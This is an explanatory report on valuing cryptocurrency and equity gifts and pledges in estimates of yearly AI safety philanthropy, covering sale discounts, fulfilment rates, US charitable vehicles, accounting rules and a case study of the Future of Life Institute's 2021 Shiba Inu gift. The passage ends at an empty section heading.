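# Valuing Cryptocurrency and Equity Pledges in Estimates of AI Safety Philanthropy

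## What is being valued, and why the method matters

Philanthropy for AI safety pays for work meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. The money goes to technical research, tests of new models, policy work and courses for people who want to enter the field. Most of it comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, or from foundations and funds that spend those fortunes for them. An estimate of yearly philanthropic spending on catastrophic AI risk gives the total, in dollars, that donors paid in one calendar year to the organisations and people who do this work.

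Most estimates of AI safety philanthropy come from adding up grants. A compiler takes the lists that funders publish, decides which grants belong to AI safety, and totals them by year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for instance, covers the 89 organisations recommended for funding in 2025 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It sorts each organisation into one or two causes based on its website, and finds that about 86% of the round's $34 million, or some $29 million, went to AI. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) uses the same kind of data for effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a dollar does the most good.

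These sums are uncertain even when all the gifts are in cash. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest on the forum LessWrong, warns that it may count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving (the largest funder in the field, formerly Open Philanthropy) also supports groups that make their own grants. Its compiler does not know how much Coefficient gave without publishing it. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the compiler estimated the 2026 figure by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at year-end to $266 million in June. This is reasonable, but would probably give too high a figure if a few very large grants happened to fall in the spring.

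Tokens and company shares pose a harder problem, because their price can move several-fold in a year and because the holdings are far larger than current spending. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a scenario model from July 2026, starts from $310.7 billion of assets, part of which might one day fund the field, and compares them with a baseline of $0.22 billion in actual funding for 2025. A small change in how those assets are valued can exceed a year's funding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values one set of charitable commitments in shares of the AI company Anthropic at $156 billion, $144 billion or $136 billion, depending on the choice of share price from a single week in November 2026. The $20 billion gap between the highest and lowest values is about ninety times Chuzeville's 2025 baseline.

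### One gift, three figures

Suppose a donor gives a charity one million cryptocurrency tokens on a day when exchanges quote the token at $10, and the charity announces a gift of $10 million. This figure is the nominal value, which is the number of tokens or shares multiplied by a quoted price on a stated date, called the valuation date.

The charity sells everything the same afternoon. Only a few buyers are willing to pay $10, the price drops as the charity works through the rest, and the average comes out at $6. The charity now has $6 million in the bank. This is the liquidated value, the cash that a holder receives, or can realistically expect, from a sale. The sale discount, the percentage by which liquidated value falls short of nominal value on the same date, is 40%. (Had the charity sold over three months, part of the shortfall would have been ordinary price movement, and the discount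 would be harder to isolate.)

The charity has $6 million and grants $600,000 a year to AI safety researchers. Its payout rate, the share of a charitable pool granted in one year, starts at 10%. If the money earns nothing, it will last ten years.

$10 million, $6 million and $0.6 million a year are all correct figures for the same gift. $10 million is the market value of what the donor handed over, $6 million is the most the charity can ever spend, excluding investment returns, and $600,000 is what the researchers get this year. Entering $10 million as spending in the year of the gift overstates that year's spending by a factor of almost seventeen, and entering $6 million overstates it by a factor of ten. Entering both the $6 million gift and the first $600,000 of grants counts that $600,000 twice. Leaving out the gift because it came in an unusual currency is also wrong, since it omits $600,000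 a year from the total for a decade.

### Stock and flow

The $6 million in that example is a stock, an amount that exists at a moment, as are wealth, endowments and pledged shares. The $600,000 is a flow, an amount that moves over a period, measured here in dollars per year. Annual grantmaking is also a flow. Comparing or adding stocks and flows requires first specifying how fast the stock will turn into spending.

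Comparing pledges with past grants can be a useful way to convey scale. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts the pledges of Anthropic's founders at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation at the time. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its entire history. But the comparison doesn't show how much money would arrive in 2027 or any other year, which a charity needs to know to plan its budget.

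In the base case of Chuzeville's model, $310.7 billion of assets yields about $6.84 billion a year for AI safety from 2028, or 2.2% of the pool. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, holds a stake 2.8 times as large as the pool from Anthropic's founders ($221.5 billion against $78.3 billion), but the founders' pool yields more for AI safety each year ($3.68 billion against $3.17 billion). Both results depend on Chuzeville's assumptions about the speed of sales, the payout rate and the share that goes to AI safety, and he presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast. Still, the difference in ranking is a good reason to distrust any ranking of future funders by wealth alone.

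### Pledge, gift and grant

A pledge is a stated intention or promise to give later. Some pledges are legally binding, but those that matter most for AI safety generally are not. Signatories of the Giving What We Can pledge promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but Transformer points out that nothing forces them to follow through. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's listing documents describe its founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable". An estimator therefore needs a fulfilment rate for any pledge, which is the share of the promised amount that donors eventually give.

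A gift is a completed transfer that the donor can no longer take back, so its fulfilment rate is 100% by definition. If the money was never properly the donor's, however, the donor's creditors may still be able to recover it. The field learned this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its bankruptcy led to clawbacks of grants from the Future Fund, the exchange's charitable arm.

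A grant is money that a funder pays to an organisation or person that does the work. Yearly spending estimates count grants. When one grantmaker funds another, they count only the last payment in the chain.

The same money can pass through all of these stages years apart. An employee might pledge shares in 2026, transfer them to a charitable account in 2028 and recommend grants from that account until 2040. Three compilers could each accurately record a different one of these events, and together they would count the same shares three times in different years.

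### Where money waits between the gift and the grant

Much of the gap between gift and grant comes from the legal vehicle the donor chooses. The rules below are those of the United States, where most of the relevant donors live.

A donor-advised fund is an account, run by an established charity, to which a donor gives irrevocably and from which the donor later recommends grants. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Donor advised funds*, the charity has legal control of the money once the donor has contributed it, while the donor keeps "advisory privileges" over how to invest and distribute it. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What are donor-advised funds?* adds that the transfer counts as a complete charitable gift, so the donor takes the tax deduction immediately. No rule requires the account to pay out anything in a given year. A transfer into a donor-advised fund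 is therefore a gift with a fulfilment rate of 100%, but it may produce no grants for a long time.

Donor-advised funds are not idle on average. TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes an annual survey in which American funds received $89.64 billion from donors in 2024, granted $64.89 billion, and held $326.45 billion at the end of the year. The survey's payout rate of 25.3% fits the assets at the start of the year, about $256 billion. Measured against year-end assets, the rate would be about 20%, so it matters which balance a payout rate refers to, especially when prices are rising quickly. An average over 3.56 million accounts is also weak evidence about the accounts of a handful of new billionaires, who may behave differently from somebody with $20,000 to give.

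A private foundation is a charity with its own endowment, usually from one donor or family. Each year it must distribute at least 5% of the value of its investment assets, net of any debt it took on to buy them. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% on the undistributed amount, and a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall after a warning, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A foundation can count money set aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects toward the minimum, and can carry any excess distributions forward for five years.

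Several details of the 5% rule matter to an estimator with volatile assets:

- The base is a 12-month average of asset values, according to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*. If a foundation's shares double in price for the last month of the year only, its minimum rises by about 8%.
- Pledges stay out of the base. PKF O'Connor Davies, an accounting firm, lists them among the usual exclusions, so a promise of shares to a foundation creates no duty to spend until the shares arrive.
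- "Payout" in this sense is wider than grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *FAQ* (2026) includes programme-related investments and part of the foundation's administrative and capital costs in the term.
- The minimum says nothing about cause. A foundation can meet it in full without paying a dollar for AI safety.

Another loophole of sorts is that foundations can make grants to donor-advised funds. Helen Flannery, whose work TaxProf Blog also quotes, notes that the charities running those funds report their grantees only in aggregate, never account by account. A foundation's "grant" may therefore just move money from one holding place to another, and a compiler working from public lists cannot trace it further.

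The charitable company, usually a limited liability company (LLC), is the least restricted of these vehicles. The model is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, through which Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged in December 2015 to give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they chose an LLC, which can make grants, invest and engage in political advocacy without a foundation's limits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that an LLC is exempt from foundations' 5% payout rule and has fewer disclosure duties, but its owners generally get no charitable deduction until the company gives money to a nonprofit.

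Anthropic also chose an LLC in October 2026 for the fund that is to hold 5% of its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives flexibility "between different forms of giving" as the reason. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company need not give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. If Dean is right, shares held by an LLC that the donor still owns do not meet the definition of a gift. An estimator should treat them as a pledge and apply a fulfilment rate, however firm the announcement sounds.

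The minimum annual payout on the $6 million from the invented example depends on the vehicle that holds it. A foundation must pay out about $300,000 a year at first, some of which may cover office costs. A donor-advised fund or an LLC has no minimum, and the donor can also withdraw the principal from the LLC.

### The order of the work

Three kinds of volatile asset matter for AI safety philanthropy: cryptocurrency tokens, private company shares and listed shares. Founders and early buyers of cryptocurrencies hold tokens. One of them, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute a vast quantity of Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest holder of private company shares, with 26% of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) described this stake in October, when OpenAI had not yet listed on a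 stock exchange. Anthropic's founders, staff and new fund hold listed shares, since the company's stock began trading on 19 November 2026.

The same sequence of steps works for all of them:

1. Count the units. Find the number of tokens or shares and who owns them. A percentage of a company is no use until the total number of shares is known.
2. Choose a price and a valuation date, and write both down. Units multiplied by price give the nominal value.
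3. Estimate the cash. Apply a sale discount to reach the liquidated value.
4. Ask how much the donor will give. For a completed gift the fulfilment rate is 100%; for a pledge it is a judgement about people.
5. Ask what the money will go to. The cause share is the part of the giving that goes to reducing catastrophic AI risk.
6. Ask when. The payout rate, and the date on which payments can begin, turn the stock into a yearly flow.

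In one line:

yearly spending = units × price × (1 − sale discount) × fulfilment rate × cause share × payout rate

For the invented gift, this is 1,000,000 × $10 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or $600,000 a year. Suppose instead that the donor only pledged the tokens, the estimator expects three-quarters of them to arrive, and the charity splits its grants evenly between AI safety and malaria. The estimate then falls to $225,000 a year, although the headline value is still $10 million.

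Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and a given percentage error in the cause share matters as much as the same error in the price. Some factors are known more precisely than others. A blockchain or company filing may give the exact number of units, while the fulfilment rate can be little more than a guess. The factors can also affect one another. A larger sale tends to bring a deeper discount, and a donor whose shares have lost half their value may become slower to give. The formula describes one year. In later years, the payout rate applies to whatever is left in the pool, valued at that year's price if the charity has not yet sold.

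## Choosing a price and estimating the cash from a sale

The number of units is usually easy to establish when estimating liquidated value. Choosing the price and the sale discount takes judgement, and many published figures simply use a headline price with no discount.

### Prices for tokens and listed shares

A listed share has an official closing price every trading day, which is good enough for most purposes. Tokens trade around the clock on many exchanges, so "the price on 12 May" could mean the price at midnight in London, the day's high or an average, and these can differ widely when the price is volatile. A volume-weighted average (the total value traded that day divided by the number of tokens traded) is the best choice because it reflects what the typical seller received. The day's high is the worst choice because almost nobody sold at that price.

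Prices on the day of the transfer are the right ones for estimating what the donor gave, and prices on the days of sale for estimating what the charity could spend. For a holding that nobody has sold yet, the latest price is better than an average of the past few months because it already reflects those months' news. Small differences in date can still change the estimated value of a large holding a great deal, as Canelakes's three values for the Anthropic commitments showed.

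### Prices for private company shares

A private company's shares have no daily price. The valuation that newspapers report comes from the company's last funding round, in which it sold new shares to investors. This "post-money valuation" is the price of a new share multiplied by the number of all the company's shares, old and new. If a company sells one million new shares at $100 and has ten million shares afterwards, its post-money valuation is $1 billion.

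This assumes that all ten million shares are worth the same, which is rarely true. Investors in a funding round normally buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and staff lacks. The most typical is a liquidation preference, which means that if somebody buys the company, preferred holders can take their money back before common holders receive anything.

Suppose the company in the example is equally likely to be sold for $1.5 billion or $50 million. In the good case, the investors convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones, and every share gets $150. In the bad case, the investors take the whole $50 million, which is $50 for each of their shares, and the ordinary holders get nothing. On average, a preferred share is therefore worth $100, which is what the investors paid, but an ordinary share is worth only $75. The company as a whole is worth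 $775 million.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) did this calculation in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, using the terms in the legal filings of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. They attribute the gap to the protections given to recent investors: 30% of the companies had given them seniority over all other investors, 24% a veto over a stock market listing at a lower price, and 15% a guaranteed return if the company listed. Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022) adds that the newest investors often get the best terms, so the headline valuation uses the price of the company's most valuable shares.

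The 56% is how far the headline price exceeds the fair price, so an estimator who starts from the headline price has to divide by 1.56, which lowers it by 36%, not 56%.

Even 36% would be a risky choice for any particular company, because it is an average from before 2020 and the gap depends on the terms of each deal. Strebulaev told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that some unicorns had promised their preferred shareholders so much that the ordinary shares were nearly worthless. But a preference matters little if a company is worth many times what its investors paid, because it only has an effect if the company collapses. When a company lists on a stock market, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and the preference disappears. An estimator should therefore look for the terms first and use the average only if they are secret.

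A tender offer often gives a better price for valuing staff shares. The company or a group of outside investors offers to buy existing shares from staff and early holders at a fixed price, so buyers have paid that price for the kind of share a donor is likely to hold. But companies usually cap how much each person may sell, so the price comes from sales of a small fraction of the shares, and buyers may pay extra to get into a company that is hard to invest in.

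The third source is an appraisal that the board obtains, usually from an outside firm, to set the exercise price of staff stock options. In the United States it is called a 409A valuation, after the section of the tax code that makes it necessary. It values ordinary shares directly and allows for preferences. It tends to be low, since a low exercise price benefits staff and the appraiser has little reason to raise it. The appraisal is a reasonable lower bound, and the price from the last round is a reasonable upper bound.

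Appraisals usually include a further reduction, the discount for lack of marketability. This is how much less, in percentage terms, a share is worth when its holder cannot readily sell it than an identical share with a ready market. Unlike a sale discount, which comes from selling a large amount at once, it applies even to a single share.

One common way to estimate the marketability discount is to price a put option. A holder who cannot sell for six months risks a fall in the price. A put option, which gives the right to sell at today's price at the end of the period, would remove that risk, so its cost is a rough guide to the discount a buyer would want. If interest is ignored, the cost as a fraction of the share price is about 0.4 × annual volatility × √(years), where volatility is the standard deviation of the price changes. For a share with a volatility of 50% a year, this gives about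 14% for six months and 28% for two years. An appraisal probably already includes this discount, so an estimator who subtracts it from the appraised value would be counting it twice.

### What a charity's accounts record

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting rules for American companies and charities, leaves charities much less choice. According to guidance from the accounting firm PwC, which quotes the rules, a charity must record a contribution at fair value in the period when it receives it. Fair value is the price the holder would get for the asset in an orderly sale between market participants on the measurement date. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (2023) defines an orderly sale as one that allows the usual time for marketing, which excludes a forced liquidation.

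For a token or listed share with an active market, fair value generally equals nominal value, however large the holding. The accounting firm Grant Thornton points to a paragraph in the fair value rules that forbids a discount for the size of the holding, because size is a feature of the holder and not of the asset. A charity that owns a tenth of a token's supply would have to use the same price per token as someone who owns five tokens.

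Promises follow a different set of rules:

- A charity records an unconditional promise as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money will arrive over several years.
- It records a conditional promise only once it has substantially met the condition, as PwC explains. Raising matching funds would be a typical example.
- It does not record an intention to give at all. The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a donor who says that he has put a charity in his will. That is ordinarily an intention, but a legally enforceable document committing him to the gift can turn it into a promise that the charity may record.

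A founder's voluntary, revocable statement that she will give away most of her shares is an intention, and no charity's accounts will show it.

FASB's 2023 update, ASU 2023-08, requires holders of cryptocurrency to report it at fair value in every reporting period. Under the older rules, most holders recorded a token's falls in price but not its rises until they sold it. If a charity received a token at $10, and the price fell to $4 and then recovered to $12, its accounts would still have shown $4. The update applies to all entities, including charities, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2024. It covers only fungible tokens that give no enforceable claim on other assets and that the holder did not issue itself. FASB voted in November 2025 to work on widening this scope, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Transfers Under Accounting Microscope in US Project* (2025).

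For an estimator, the disclosures are the most useful part of the new standard. A charity must now list the name, number of units, cost and fair value of each significant token it holds, so recent accounts can supply both the units and a price. Unfortunately, the disclosures can omit tokens that a charity sells quickly, which is where they would help most. A charity that converts tokens into cash "nearly immediately" after receiving them can leave them out of the yearly reconciliation of its token holdings. If it sold them all before the year ended, the list of holdings will not show them either.

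ASU 2022-03 covers shares that the holder has agreed by contract not to sell for a time. PwC contrasts two cases from FASB's example. If a holder has shares from a private placement that nobody may sell on an exchange until the company registers them, the restriction is a feature of the shares, and their fair value should allow for it. If a holder of ordinary listed shares has signed an agreement not to sell, the restriction applies only to that holder, who must use the full market price.

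In September 2026 FASB conceded part of the case against this rule by issuing an exception that requires investment companies, such as mutual funds, to apply a discount. Its chair, Richard Jones, said in a statement quoted by the Journal of Accountancy that the existing guidance could give values that don't reflect how market participants would price the shares. The exception becomes compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 and does not cover charities. While the change was still a proposal, Accounting Today, a trade publication, asked whether the same treatment should apply to everybody. For now, two holders of the same locked-up shares can correctly report different values for them.

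The figures for gifts in kind also appear in Form 990, the public annual return that most sizeable US charities file. Line 1g of Part VIII gives the total of non-cash contributions. A charity with more than $25,000 of them must also fill in Schedule M, which breaks them down by type. In the IRS's draft of the 2025 schedule, listed shares go on line 9, shares in unlisted corporations on line 10, and interests in partnerships and LLCs on line 11. The IRS treats donated tokens as non-cash contributions, as its answers reproduced in CapinCrouse's *Nonprofit Resources* confirm. Cryptocurrency has no line of its own, so it would naturally go under "Other" on lines 25 to 28. A large entry there is a good sign of a token gift.

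A charity must report gifts on Schedule M even if it sold them immediately, but for shares the "number" column counts gifts rather than shares, so a reader cannot work out the price per share. Another column gives the method used to value the gifts, and if the entry is "selling price", the figure is already close to liquidated value. A charity that sells donated property within three years must generally report the amount it received to the IRS and the donor on Form 8282, but that form is not part of the public return.

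Correct accounts can still mislead a spending estimate. For the invented gift of tokens, the accounts would show $10 million of contributions and a $4 million loss on sale. The contributions line gives the nominal value, and subtracting the loss still doesn't give the yearly grants. The same charity might also receive an unconditional promise of $3 million over three years. It would book nearly all of this in the first year (slightly less than $3 million, because money due later is worth less today), and its reported revenue would then fall sharply while its budget stayed level. For yearly spending, the expense side of the accounts is a far better guide than the revenue side.

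### The square-root rule

Accounts may show how much a past sale raised. For a future sale, or a past one with no published proceeds, the estimator needs a way to predict the sale discount.

Large holders don't sell everything with one order. They split the sale into many small trades over hours or days, and researchers call the whole series a metaorder. The series pushes the price down as it goes, an effect known as market impact. A simple rule describes its average size:

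price fall by the end of the sale ≈ Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the number of units sold, V is the number that the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a constant somewhere below or around 1. The square root means that a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far. (Several well-known economic models predicted that the effect would be proportional to size.)

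The seller loses only part of this fall, because the early trades go through at better prices than the last ones. The sale discount is the average shortfall across the sale, which is two-thirds of the final shortfall if the price falls along the square-root curve.

Much evidence supports the rule, at least for ordinary sales. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) surveys the Tokyo stock exchange and tabulates earlier studies, in which the exponent clusters around 0.5, the value for an exact square root. One of those studies, of 29,509 metaorders that Citigroup executed in the US stock market from 2001 to 2003, found an exponent of 0.6.

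*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the rule on Apple shares, using every event on the Nasdaq exchange over 178 trading days. The data were anonymous, so the researchers had to reconstruct which trades belonged together. A square root fitted much better than a straight line or a logarithm. When the researchers randomly shuffled which trades were buys and which were sells, the link between a metaorder and the direction of the price fell from 86% to 51%, which is about chance, so the result does not seem to come from the reconstruction. They estimated Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, so the method gives Y only to within about a factor of two.

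The square-root rule also holds for Bitcoin. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) identified about a million metaorders on a Bitcoin-dollar exchange and found that the rule held across sizes differing by a factor of 10,000, even though the market was young and had few professional traders. The paper covers only Bitcoin, which is the most heavily traded token.

*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that there are many theories of why the rule works and no consensus. If prices fall because other traders suspect that a big seller knows something, a charity that everyone knows is selling a gift to fund its work should lose less than the rule predicts. If prices fall mechanically, just because trades use up the available buyers, the charity should lose as much as any other seller. *The "double" square-root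 law* (2025) found support for the mechanical explanation in Tokyo data that identify individual traders, since the same pattern already appeared in the small trades that make up a metaorder. On that evidence, a charity shouldn't count on losing less than the rule predicts.

### Two worked examples

For example, a foundation might sell 2 million listed shares at a price of $200, nominally worth $400 million. If the daily volume is 20 million shares and the daily volatility is 2%, the sale is a tenth of a day's volume. With Y at 0.69, the price falls by 0.69 × 2% × √0.1, or 0.44%. The average discount is two-thirds of this, 0.29%, so the foundation loses about $1.2 million. With Y at 0.34, it loses about $0.6 million. Both losses are too small to change a spending estimate.

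Suppose a charity sells tokens with a nominal value of $200 million. The token is thinly traded, with a daily volatility of 15% and a daily volume worth $20 million, so the sale equals ten days' volume. The price falls by 0.69 × 15% × √10, or 33%, and the average discount is 22%. The charity receives about $156 million. With Y at 1, a common rough choice, instead of 0.69, it would receive about $137 million.

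The table applies the same inputs, with Y at 0.69, to sales of different sizes.

| Asset | Nominal value sold | Days of volume | Price fall by the end | Sale discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed share | $400 million | 0.1 | 0.44% | 0.29% |
| Listed share | $20 billion | 5 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Thin token | $2 million | 0.1 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Thin token | $200 million | 10 | 33% | 22% |
| Thin token | $2 billion | 100 | 104% | no sensible answer |

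Selling $2 million of the token costs about the same percentage as selling $20 billion of the share. The result in the last row is impossible, because a price cannot fall by more than 100%.

### Where the rule stops being reliable

The rule fails well before that last row. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits it to sales that are neither very fast nor very slow and that make up a small enough share of trading volume during the sale. Metaorders typically take between several minutes and several days, but the charity with the thin token would need 100 days if it kept to 10% of daily volume. To finish in a day, it would have to sell ten times the usual daily volume, and the effect of that can't be estimated from studies of normal trading. The 22% is therefore an extrapolation, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

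Very small orders also depart from the rule, according to *Order flow and price formation* (2021), because their impact is closer to proportional to their size. This hardly matters to an estimator, since the costs are tiny. The same review mentions that a logarithmic curve fitted one large set of institutional trades better than a square root did. A logarithmic curve flattens more at large sizes, so the square root might overstate the cost of the biggest sales. The Apple data favoured the square root, so the question is unresolved.

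*Market Impact* (2022), a review of the field, describes the impact of a single order as highly sensitive to market conditions, while the impact of metaorders, which are split into many smaller orders, is stable. A holder who sells everything at once therefore can't rely on the square-root rule. Many tokens trade in automated pools, where a program holds the token and another currency and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the most common design, the sale discount before fees is the number of tokens sold divided by the total of the tokens sold and those already in the pool. Selling as many tokens as the pool contains gives a discount of 50%, and selling nine times as many gives 90%.

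The inputs can also be wrong, particularly for tokens. Some exchanges have inflated their reported volume with trades in which the buyer and seller are the same person. If the true volume is a quarter of the reported figure, the predicted discount doubles. It's safest to use volume only from exchanges where the charity could sell. Other traders usually don't know that a metaorder is under way, but a famous donor's gift of tokens may be in the headlines before the charity sells any of them, as with the Future of Life Institute's Shiba Inu tokens. The price may then drop before the first sale, and the rule doesn't account for that drop.

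The rule predicts the average discount over many sales, and in any one sale ordinary market movement can affect the price far more than the discount does. Selling $20 billion of the listed share at 10% of volume takes 50 trading days. With a daily volatility of 2%, the average sale price over those days has a standard deviation of about 8% around the starting price, while the expected sale discount is 2%. For heavily traded shares, the price on the days of sale matters much more than the sale discount. For thinly traded tokens both matter, and an estimator should give a wide range. If a bank has bought the whole block at a negotiated price, or the charity has published its proceeds, the estimator should use those figures instead of the rule.

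### Lock-ups

A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. Grant Thornton describes it as a contract between the insiders and the underwriters, the banks that manage the listing. Some lock-ups let an insider give shares away if the recipient accepts the same restriction. The gift is then complete, but the charity still has to wait for the cash.

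A lock-up mainly affects the estimated timing of the cash. If a charity's shares are locked up until next summer, it can make grants this spring only by borrowing against them or using other money. An estimate of what the shares would fetch today also needs a marketability discount, such as the 14% from the option calculation for six months at 50% volatility. An estimate of how much cash the charity will have after the lock-up needs no such discount, because the charity isn't selling to a buyer who wants to be paid for waiting. The current price is then a fair central guess, but the range around it is wide. At 50% volatility, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the price after six months will be below 70% or above 142% of today's.

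Some shareholders still can't sell freely after the lock-up ends. Rule 144 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, generally limits what a company's directors, senior executives and controlling shareholders can sell on the market in any three months to the greater of 1% of the outstanding shares or the average weekly trading volume. Many other holders become free to sell on the day the lock-up ends, so the V in the square-root rule should be the volume expected after that day, which may be quite different from the volume in the first weeks of trading, when few shares were available.

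### Giving shares or selling them first

The same shares can produce different amounts for charity depending on who sells them. In the United States, a donor who has held listed shares for more than a year can give them to a public charity, including a donor-advised fund, without owing tax on the gain. The donor can generally also deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income, and the charity pays no tax when it sells them. A donor who sells the shares first owes capital gains tax, at a federal rate of up to 23.8%.

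For a founder whose shares cost almost nothing, nearly the whole price is gain. If the founder gives $10 million of shares directly, the charity receives $10 million less the sale discount. If the founder sells them first, $7.62 million is left to give after federal tax, or about $6.3 million for a Californian who also pays the top state rate of 13.3%. The founder could deduct a cash gift too, which would recover some of the tax. But the deduction is generally limited each year to 60% of income for cash and 30% for appreciated shares given to public charities, and any excess can be carried forward for five years. A founder whose wealth is mostly unsold shares may have too little income to use much of it. The IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025) is the official guide to the deduction.

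The rules are less generous for gifts to a private foundation. The donor can normally deduct the full market value only of listed shares, and only up to 10% of the company's stock. For private shares and tokens, the deduction is limited to what the donor paid, which may be close to zero for an early holder. Such a donor therefore has a reason to wait for a listing or use a donor-advised fund, which affects when the money arrives and whether a minimum payout applies to it.

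Tokens also need more paperwork. JD Supra's *Valuing Noncash Charitable Donations, Including Digital Assets* reports the IRS Chief Counsel's view that a donor who deducts more than $5,000 of cryptocurrency needs a qualified appraisal, even if an exchange publishes a price. As a result, the donor's tax return and the charity's accounts may list different values for the same tokens on the same day, and neither has to match the cash the charity gets from selling them.

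An estimator should find out what the donor has promised. If the donor has promised shares, gains tax does not enter the calculation. If the promise is the proceeds of a sale, or a percentage of the donor's wealth after tax, the formula needs an extra factor of one minus the tax rate, and leaving it out can overstate the gift by a third or more. Donors whose tokens or shares are worth less than they paid do better to sell them, claim the loss against other gains and give the cash, so gifts made after a crash are more likely to arrive as dollars, which need no valuation.

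## The Future of Life Institute's 2021 Shiba Inu gift

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It spent about $470,000 in 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it Shiba Inu tokens that the institute valued at $665.9 million, and this gift has paid for nearly all its work since.

The gift is one of the easiest volatile gifts to follow because the institute's tax returns are public up to 2024. However, the public figures don't include the number of tokens the institute received or the dates it sold them.

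### How the tokens changed hands

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a meme coin, a token whose appeal rests largely on internet jokes. Its founder, known only by the alias Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and sent half of the supply to Buterin, who had not asked for it. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports Ryoshi's explanation that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI, policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) reports that the creators sent the tokens so they could use Buterin's name in their marketing.

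By the spring of 2021 the price had risen sharply, and Buterin wanted to get rid of the tokens before it collapsed. He sold what he could for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Malwa writes that he then split the remainder in half between the institute and the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund (CryptoRelief). This can't be literally right, because Buterin destroyed most of his original tokens later that May, so "half" is better read as meaning that the two gifts were similar in size.

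Buterin announced the CryptoRelief gift on 12 May 2021. It consisted of more than 50 trillion SHIB and other meme tokens, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion, plus 500 ether worth $1.8 million. The price of SHIB then fell 33%, according to McGregor and colleagues in Fortune. Two other coins that Buterin had given away, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell 44% and 57%.

Traders were reacting to the news that a holder who was supposed never to sell had passed his tokens to somebody who would. The charity, CryptoRelief, was still working out how to sell, so its selling doesn't explain the fall. The whole market was also weak, and ether lost 10% in the same 24 hours. If SHIB would otherwise have moved in line with ether, the news lowered its price by about 26% (0.67 ÷ 0.90 = 0.74). Even this estimate is probably too high, since meme coins tend to swing more than ether.

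The gift's estimated value depended as much on the hour of the valuation as on the day. CryptoRelief's tokens were first valued at $1.2 billion, then at about $800 million after the price fell by a third, while Fortune still put them at over $1 billion when it published on 13 May. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told the magazine that the "real dollar amount is likely much lower" because too few buyers were trading SHIB to absorb 50 trillion tokens.

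### The $665.9 million in the tax return

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax returns, shows $670.5 million of contributions in 2021. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* lists $665,882,523 of that as non-cash, which confirms the figure that news reports usually give as $665.8 million.

InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* attributes the whole amount to Buterin. The line covers non-cash gifts from every donor, so the amount is an upper limit on his gift. The error can't be large, because the institute's total contributions never exceeded $3.3 million in any earlier year.

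The $665.9 million figure is a nominal value based on the quoted price on the day the tokens arrived. If the institute received 50 trillion SHIB, as CryptoRelief did, it used a price of about 1.3 thousandths of a cent per token. The $1.2 billion estimate for CryptoRelief's gift implies a price of up to 2.4 thousandths of a cent. Either the institute received fewer tokens or it received them after the price had dropped.

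Every transfer on the Ethereum blockchain is public, so anyone who can identify the institute's wallet could settle the question by checking how many tokens it received and when.

The fulfilment rate for this gift doesn't need to be estimated. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Buterin's donation as "large and unconditional" and says that he has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. He can't take the money back, even if he disagrees with how the institute uses it.

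### Whose $500 million?

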